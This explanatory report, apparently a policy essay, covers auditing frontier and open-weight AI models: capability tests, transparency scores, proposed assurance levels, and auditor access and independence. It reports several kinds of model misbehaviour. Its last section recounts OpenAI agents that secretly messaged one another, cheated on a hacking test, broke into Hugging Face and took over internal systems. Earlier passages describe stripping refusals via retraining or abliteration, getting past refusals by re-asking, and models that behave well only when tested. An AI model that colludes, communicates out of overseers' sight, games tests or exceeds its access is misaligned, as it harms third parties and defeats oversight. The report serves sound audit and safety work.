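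The two institutes tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, before its weights were released. Moonshot had begun offering the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published on July 23, the institutes write that they ran only some of their hacking tests because of the model's "hosting setup". Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is therefore based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

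The joint report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had given it 21.4% two weeks earlier. A difference in set-up may well explain the gap. A third party could check this, since the weights haven't changed and ExploitBench is public.

Once Moonshot had published the weights, independent researchers could also test them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a self-published study, compared the model on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, with the published weights on another company's servers and no filter. The comparison is useful because a customer who sees a model behave well can't tell whether the model or the filter is responsible. But the model reasoned before answering in only one of the two set-ups, so any difference in behaviour might not be due to the filter.

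### Weights without the data

None of these testers could see the training data for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. In fully open development, the developer also publishes the training data, the training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The best-known examples are the OLMo models from Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

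Such releases are rare. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026. None came with the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

Only someone with access to a model's training data can establish whether it included a test's questions. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and 100 of them were in the training data. The model gets 95 of those right, and 240 of the other 400. Its published score is 67%, but it scores only 60% on the questions that weren't in the training data. Someone with the data can search it for the test questions, exclude the 100 they find and calculate the lower score.

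Someone with only a model's weights can look for signs that it was trained on a test's solutions by writing new questions and seeing whether its score drops, but a drop can have other causes. CAISI found GLM-5.2 only 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public test of fixing software bugs, but 36 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of translating programs. Solutions to the public test may have been in GLM-5.2's training data, or the model may be worse at translating programs than at fixing them. A search of the training data would show whether the solutions were there.

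Outsiders can use checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, to trace the origin of an unwanted behavior, which the finished weights don't record. Testing the checkpoints in sequence shows roughly when the behavior appeared, and so which data or change in training probably caused it.

### Do developers who release weights disclose more?

A company can release its model's weights without disclosing how it made the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether the company discloses a particular fact about its main model or its practices. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored every item separately, and the companies could then correct or dispute the scores. The average score was about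 41 out of 100.

By the paper's figures, the five companies scored on an open-weight model averaged about 50, while the other eight averaged about 35. IBM, which scored 95, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which scored 66, account for the whole advantage. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for the closed developers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, puts DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, and concludes that openness correlates with transparency but does not guarantee it.

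IBM is also not a frontier developer, so it had less to lose by publishing its methods than a company that hopes to lead the field. It estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, about a hundredth of the cost of a frontier training run in 2025.

The scores by subject reveal more than the totals. This table compares the five open-weight developers with Anthropic and OpenAI, whom the researchers scored on closed models. Each figure is the percentage of a subject's indicators for which the company disclosed enough information.

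| Subject | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| How it acquired its data | 100 | 92 | 17 | 33 | 17 | 25 | 8 |
| What the data contained | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks, and tests for them | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
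| Monitoring after release | 100 | 71 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 57 | 71 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are good at disclosing basic facts such as a model's size and design, though anybody could read much of this from the released files. They disclose far less about risks and safeguards than Anthropic and OpenAI do. So for the best-known open models, an outsider can run almost any safety test but knows little about which tests the developer ran. With Claude or ChatGPT, an outsider can run fewer tests but knows more about the ones the developer ran.

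IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that others could use to train its model, and the only one whose risk tests outsiders could reproduce. None of the 13 disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

The index has some weaknesses as evidence. It covers models that were current in May 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. It gives points for disclosure, so a company could earn points by candidly describing a poor safety test. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made some of the others stricter and left only nine unchanged. Much of the fall may come from the new indicators, although some companies did stop publishing things they had published before.

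The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, surveyed nine developers for a safety ranking in 2026. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the French open-model developer Mistral did not respond. Mistral came last and told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models.

### What a release costs

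If someone gets around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can strengthen them, ban the user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who releases the weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy the files, share them and run them on machines that nobody monitors.

Refusals offer little protection, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse or use abliteration, which finds and removes the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusals in place and tried to get around them only with clever prompts, so its results understate how easily people could misuse the model. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

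It is hard to see how a developer could keep the benefit and avoid this cost, because an auditor who strips out the refusals to see what the model can do is using exactly the access that an attacker wants. (Weights also help competitors catch up, which was Bostrom's worry about algorithms. The AI 2040 plan tries to avoid the misuse problem by publishing research without the weights.)

Audits of released weights also come too late to prevent a release. CAISI published its report 22 days after GLM-5.2 came out. If CAISI had found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Z.ai could not have recalled or changed the copies people had already downloaded. CAISI could still use the report to warn people who defend computer networks.

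UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In theory that left time to act, but Moonshot went on to release them. The report found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop exploits, and that it had completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once somebody had given it a way in, although the simulation had no active defenders and set off no alarms.

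An audit can inform the decision to release a model's weights only if it happens before they are public, which normally requires the developer's cooperation and some confidentiality. Open-weight developers therefore need private audits as much as closed developers do, and arguably more, because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

### How far behind the open models are

People often study open models to learn about the frontier. How well this works depends on how far open models lag behind it, and recent estimates of that lag range from about four to eight months.

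| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | An index of general capability | About 4, on average |
| Mozilla, from METR's data | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, cited by The Decoder | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |

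AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lag of 4.4 months the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)) as the best open model can.

A lag in months is an average, so it can hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, better than GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome for a victim. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, may explain the shortfall. AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat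 the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Some evidence suggests that open models don't lag behind closed ones on every task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that an Israeli firm, A Security, planted flaws in web applications and had seven models look for them. Two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, found 93% and 86% of the flaws per run, matching or beating all five closed models. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. The firm also tested each model inside its own hacking system, which may suit some models better than others. Still, a buyer who assumed that open models are always half a year behind would have chosen badly for this job.

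If an open model can do something dangerous, frontier developers have probably had models that can do it for some months. But an open model's inability to do something is poor evidence that frontier models can't do it, especially since developers also have unreleased internal models. If Kokotajlo's guess of a three-to-nine-month delay before release is right, and open models trail the released ones by another four to seven months, an outsider who studies open weights is looking at what the leading companies had roughly 7 to 16 months earlier.

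Habits carry over from one model to another less reliably than abilities. How willing a model is to deceive its testers depends on how its developer trained it, so GLM-5.2 could be honest where Claude is not, or the reverse. Open models are more useful for developing methods. A researcher can learn to detect deception in GLM-5.2, and a company or its auditors can then try the same technique on a closed model.

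### What the company did with it

A complete set of weights also doesn't show what people at the lab did. An outsider can measure how often GLM-5.2 helps with an exploit, but can't tell from the weights whether anyone at Z.ai measured this before the release, or objected. Alex Colville, an analyst at the research institute ASPI, writes that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

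Researchers also can't learn from the weights what a company's agents have done in its own systems; for that, they would need the company's logs. Colville found technical papers from Chinese labs that describe agents exploiting network access and in some cases crashing internal infrastructure. Readers know of these cases because the labs chose to mention them. A researcher with enough computers could run a thousand copies of the same model and watch how they behave together, but these copies would have different tasks, tools and permissions from the developer's agents, and no access to the files and messages those agents had left for one another.

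For a time, Z.ai published one record of this kind, a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. Colville reports that the list has since disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will go through state databases. Anyone can still download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for vulnerabilities, but the weights don't show which ones Z.ai has already found with it.

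## How much access an audit needs: the proposed assurance levels

Finding out what a company did with a model requires reading the company's files and questioning its staff, which few companies would let the public do. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues published a detailed plan for confidential auditors to do it instead. Many of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they know the field well and would also gain from more auditing.

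Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying claims isn't enough on its own, because a developer could keep all its promises but have promised very little. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

### What auditors would examine

The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, auditors would examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making.

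Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study the whole company because a correct finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might find a public chatbot safe while an internal model with wider permissions is not. The developer might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Two systems that are harmless alone might do damage when one can call on the other. Or the company might protect its public service with good safeguards but leave the stored weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without those safeguards.

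### Four levels of assurance

The plan sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Suppose a developer claims that its best internal model can't plan a new kind of cyberattack, and that it has trained no more capable model.

At AAL-1 (limited assurance), a small team spends a few weeks or months on one system. It can query several versions of the model, read their chains of thought and switch off the filters that block harmful requests. The company supplies an organisation chart and written statements about training. The team could report that in three weeks it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. It might miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and it would have to accept the company's word that no stronger model exists. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's earlier report on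 the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditors stay for months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get some of the model's internal information, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This could expose results the company cherry-picked or a release rule that staff ignore. But the auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving them, so they would probably miss a model the company had hidden.

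AAL-3 (high assurance) gives auditors white-box access to every model and the authority to investigate anything, for several years. They would also use compute accounting, which means tracking what the company's chips were doing. For example, a hypothetical company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its records account for 8.8 million and a frontier training run needs a million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a hidden frontier run, though they could be enough for a smaller job, such as further training of an existing model. The calculation fails if the company has chips the auditors don't know about or has recorded a training run as serving customers.

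AAL-4 (very high assurance) is for auditors who suspect that the company is deceiving them. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and rely on hardware that records its own activity in a way the company can't alter. They would also destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues take the idea from arms control and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

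| Level | Length | Rough cost | When it might be feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon, and the authors call their cost estimates very uncertain. Even so, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a frontier developer, since an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would be about a thousandth of what a frontier training run cost in 2025.

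Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose systems are within a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They suggest that the leaders could, for example, include any company that produced a system within three months of the best during the previous year. Neither level would reliably catch the secret project that worries Kokotajlo. AAL-2 is better suited to catching careless mistakes. Auditors with samples of the training logs would have had some chance of finding the error that exposed some of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function.

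### Whether more testing can make up for less access

Companies resist deep access, so it is useful to know when auditors can do without it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model a probe had access to, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

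In one task, the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. Access to the model's internal activations reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. Probes given all the internal layers averaged roughly 0.69.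 Auditors can avoid this trick by running a downloaded copy of the model instead of querying it through the company's own service.

The remaining task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models. Scores for this task are averages across the models, on the same scale. Each transcript is one query and the model's reply.

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
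|---|---|---|
| No internal activations | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Here thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. Access to further layers added almost nothing for most of the models. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can bargain over access, since a company that refuses to show its model's internals might offer more queries instead.

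The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With all the layers and all the data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on, where a system prompt told the model to deceive, and 0.67 on others. When a model changed its usual answer under pressure, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the details of one kind of lie. An auditor looking for a model that hides its own goals won't have labelled examples of such lies to train on.

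These experiments also leave out much of what the assurance levels cover. The models in the two tasks about predictions were tiny, with five inputs each. Access meant reading a model's activations, so the results don't show what an auditor would gain from retraining a model to uncover a dormant ability, or from reading logs and talking to staff. Better probes might also reveal more with the same access.

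### How many runs are enough

AI systems don't always give the same answer twice, and for this reason Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that a single test can't verify one. How many tests an auditor needs depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs this to be no more than 0.05, so

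*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so the auditor needs about 3/*p* runs. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, that is about 30,000 runs. At $10 each, they would cost $300,000, as much as a cheap AAL-1 audit.

If all 30,000 runs are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 runs. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still see it up to 100 times a day. If reviewers notice only half the cases, the auditor needs 60,000 clean runs to reach the same conclusion.

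The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is false when agents influence one another. Suppose an auditor runs 30,000 agents in 30 groups of 1,000, and the agents in each group share a message board. If one agent finds a way round a restriction and posts it, the rest of its group may copy it. In the extreme case, where all the agents in each group behave the same way, the auditor has made 30 observations and can rule out only behaviour that occurs in more than about one group in ten. Running the agents separately would make the runs independent, but the auditor would never see what the agents do together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that going from one model to many agents adds many more sources of variance, and called the result "a mess".

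The formula also assumes that the behaviour is as common in tests as in real use. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them has a *p* of zero in testing, so no number of runs will reveal the problem. Logs of what the company's agents did in their ordinary work are better evidence in this case, unless the agents knew that someone would read them. This is a strong argument for giving auditors the logs as well as the model.

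### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Companies already let outsiders read their secrets under controlled conditions. Before a merger, selected staff may study both firms' confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rooms for AI auditors, or laptops that the company monitors. The company can also divide the material so that no one auditor sees all of it.

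More technical methods protect both sides. A developer doesn't want auditors to copy its weights, and auditors don't want the developer to see their questions. One such method is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read. In principle, the weights and the questions can both go in, and only the agreed results come out.

| Method | What it is meant to do | How far it has got |
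|---|---|---|
| Secure room or monitored laptop | Let auditors read files but not take them away | In regular use in other industries |
| Secure enclave | Run a test while each side's material stays hidden from the other | Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, on small systems that were not in commercial use |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Prove a statement about a model mathematically without revealing the model | Still too slow for large-scale use |
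| Data diode | Send a few agreed measurements out of a data centre and let nothing in | A proposal for AI audits |

A company might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model its customers now use is the one the auditors tested, without giving anyone the weights. But neither proofs nor enclaves would help an auditor find out why a manager overruled an objection.

No device can make an auditor forget a training method she has read about, either. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These measures might well reduce leaks, but staff may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is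 watching, and the bar on working at two companies would leave fewer evaluators available.

### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators published their own terms on September 18, 2026, in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations had founded the forum in December 2025. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as well as Kokotajlo and Brundage.

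The letter proposes that no frontier developer own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Each developer should host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak to the board directly and publish their findings and evidence, with only temporary redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. They should be protected from lawsuits and from losing their funding if the company dislikes the result. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

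Even an evaluator who sees everything an employee sees can be deceived in the same ways as that employee. If a company restricted its best model to thirty people, an evaluator with the same access as an employee outside that group might not learn that the model existed. The letter's reference to "highly privileged" employees is therefore important.

Brundage and colleagues' plan lets the company publish a summary that the auditor certifies as fair, while under the letter evaluators publish and the company can only redact. The company's summary could be accurate and still omit the finding that most worried the auditor, unless the auditor refused to certify it.

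The letter mentions AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, as a partial model. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 lets evaluators choose their own methods, forbids payment that depends on results, and requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. An evaluation that follows it should also state who did the work, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication. METR was an early user of the standard, in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

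In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to judge it gently, and disclosing current ties wouldn't reveal that. Requiring more disclosures would address much of this, but it would help less with his concern that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back.

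### Who pays and appoints the auditor

Most evaluators rely on donations and on fees from the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many are small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence. In other fields, auditors sometimes have to keep any one client's share of their fees below 10% or 15%. To stay under 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients, and there are barely that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors may need to take on other kinds of work.

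The paper favors funding audits with money from someone other than the audited company, and requires this for AAL-3. Insurers could pay, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. A regulator could run a fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. There is little evidence about which works best, and the paper doesn't choose one, though it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

A levy wouldn't remove the pressure if the company could still pick a friendlier auditor next time. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, requires a committee of independent directors to appoint a listed American company's auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The company still pays, but the executives whose accounts are being audited don't choose the auditor.

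No such rule applies to AI audits. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and in November Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the individual members of its assessors' teams. A developer could follow the financial rule without waiting for a new law by letting independent directors choose its auditor. This would help most against executives who want to hide something from their own board. It would help less if the directors also wanted a quick release, in which case only an outside body could make a properly independent appointment.

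### False reassurance and too few auditors

An audit doesn't guarantee that nothing is wrong, though people often think it does. A company could buy an AAL-1 audit of its chatbot and advertise itself as audited, and most customers wouldn't know that the auditors had never looked at its internal models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the settings the testers tried.

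Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, what the auditors left out and the conditions under which the findings hold. A finding would lapse when the company changed something important, such as the model or its filters. These are good rules, though they depend on people reading more than the headline finding. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would accredit audit firms, repeat some of their work to check their findings, and punish bad work. Several governments would have a say in who ran it, and neither the AI companies nor the auditors would dominate its board.

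Auditing at these levels would need many more people. By the proposal's estimate in January 2026, the specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many of the other people who understand these systems have worked for the developers and own shares in them. The proposal would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let experts who hold them work on narrow technical questions if they disclosed it. It would also recruit from universities and have AI specialists work alongside large accounting and security firms.

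Legal risk might deter some auditors. A company whose share price fell after a bad report could sue an auditor that has a tiny fraction of its money, so auditors might reasonably avoid the most dangerous systems, which most need auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want it to be narrow, because if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable for harm, both would have less reason to be careful.

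Developers also need a reason to agree to an audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, said that outside assessments may help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which leaves each developer free to decide when an assessment is appropriate. Customers, including governments, could refuse to buy unaudited models, and insurers could charge more to cover them. These measures put little pressure on a company to allow an audit of a model it never sells. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some frontier developers have little interest in selling to businesses, or in releasing anything at all, and that market pressure may not be enough without regulation.

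### What internal auditors could check

Many large companies also have internal auditors, who are employees but report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Brundage and colleagues don't think they are independent enough to reassure the public. Internal auditors could still check some things that outsiders can't.

Customers' data is the clearest example, since even the evaluators' letter accepts that outsiders should not see all of it. Internal auditors could read a sample of customers' conversations to check whether the company's filters had missed people planning attacks. They could also examine the most valuable training methods without raising fears that they would soon join a rival. After an outside team had left, they could check whether managers made the promised changes.

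Internal auditors might be most useful for checking what the company shows to outside auditors. At AAL-2, outside auditors have to trust that they have a fair sample of the records and a complete list of the models. An internal auditor could compare that list with the company's record of what its chips were doing, and tell the board about any large training run missing from it. But the board might do nothing, and the company would still pay the auditor's salary. The board would find the internal auditor's report much harder to ignore if the outside auditors had a right to read it.

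## The Hugging Face incident: investigating 1,200 agents from outside

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and in the summer of 2026 three outside researchers investigated what the agents had done and why. Unlike most audits, the investigation began after a problem was known. OpenAI gave the researchers access within weeks and a great deal of material, so the case shows how far an outside investigation can get when the developer mostly cooperates.

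On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, intending each agent to work alone. The next day some of them found a way to leave one another messages and started cooperating on ways to cheat. On July 11 hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and got into some of its private data. Many of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators never learned, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

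### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face, the victim, went public first with its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, which describes an intrusion by an AI agent system. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts how OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that it already had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

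OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part in the incident on July 21. Hugging Face's engineers then published a detailed timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it was working with METR, Redwood and the security firm CrowdStrike. It gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report three weeks later, on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page report.

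| Account | What it added |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice, July 16 | An AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish |
| OpenAI's statement, July 21 | The agents were OpenAI's, and it had been testing their hacking ability |
| Hugging Face's timeline, July 27 | About 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, with times to the minute |
| A further OpenAI update, late July | The agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms |
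| OpenAI's talk, August 5 | Agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and went on attacking OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
| OpenAI's technical report, August 26 | OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks before the attack |
| METR and Redwood's report, August 26 | How many agents took part, what they wrote to one another, and why they attacked |

Hugging Face could publish first because it had its own logs and didn't need OpenAI's permission to write about them. No outsider has such logs of what the agents did inside OpenAI, and the public knows much less about their activity there. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's admission that agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" between July 13 and 19. It adds that OpenAI says little about this, and that no law required the company to publish as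 much as it did.

Hugging Face also needed a model it could use without a developer's approval. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it first tried to analyze the attack with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved malicious code. It then turned to GLM, Z.ai's family of models. METR and Redwood's researchers ran into the same kind of filter at OpenAI, and OpenAI switched it off for them.

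Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning signs OpenAI missed in general terms, and METR's chronology makes them easier to follow. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to an internal software store that OpenAI's agents shared. They were already using it to leave one another messages. On July 4, their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff began to investigate. The staff paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy on July 6 and let the tests restart the next day. By the evening of July 8, a new set of agents was exchanging messages through the new copy. OpenAI had dealt with the flaw that gave agents administrator access but had not stopped them from communicating. Replacing the store also erased the earlier messages, so the investigators could never read them.

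### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, rather than the single two-day visit originally planned. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the records. They valued this use at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they saw came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

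- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to hide what they were doing;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behavior.

OpenAI had asked for the question about the test. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

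OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the start date because an agent first gained administrator access that day, and July 13 as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The investigators could check the end date against Hugging Face's account and the agents' own records, but they had no mandate to check the start date.

The records themselves arrived in stages. A transcript here is the log of one agent's actions and its chain of thought.

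| Visit | Transcripts available | Message board entries available |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day |
| August 5 and 6 | The same 285 or so | All 1.2 million |
| August 15 and 16 | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which is why METR counts only a little over 70,000 messages and files.

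The investigators themselves discovered that the early set of transcripts was badly incomplete. In August they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched again and traced six. It then ran a larger test, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and assembled a much fuller set. When the investigators repeated their test on the new set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author.

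An auditor at AAL-2, one of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, assumes that the company's samples are typical. OpenAI's sample was not, but that doesn't necessarily mean it acted in bad faith, since it had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators could tell that transcripts were missing because each message left a trace both on the board and in its author's transcript. With the transcripts alone, they would have had no good way to estimate how many were missing.

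The gap affected the investigators' understanding as well as their statistics. Until the last visit, they thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in a joint project. It was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these quotations to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the main model. The published report opens with the same assurance as *Frontier Risk Report*, that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

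OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They write in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

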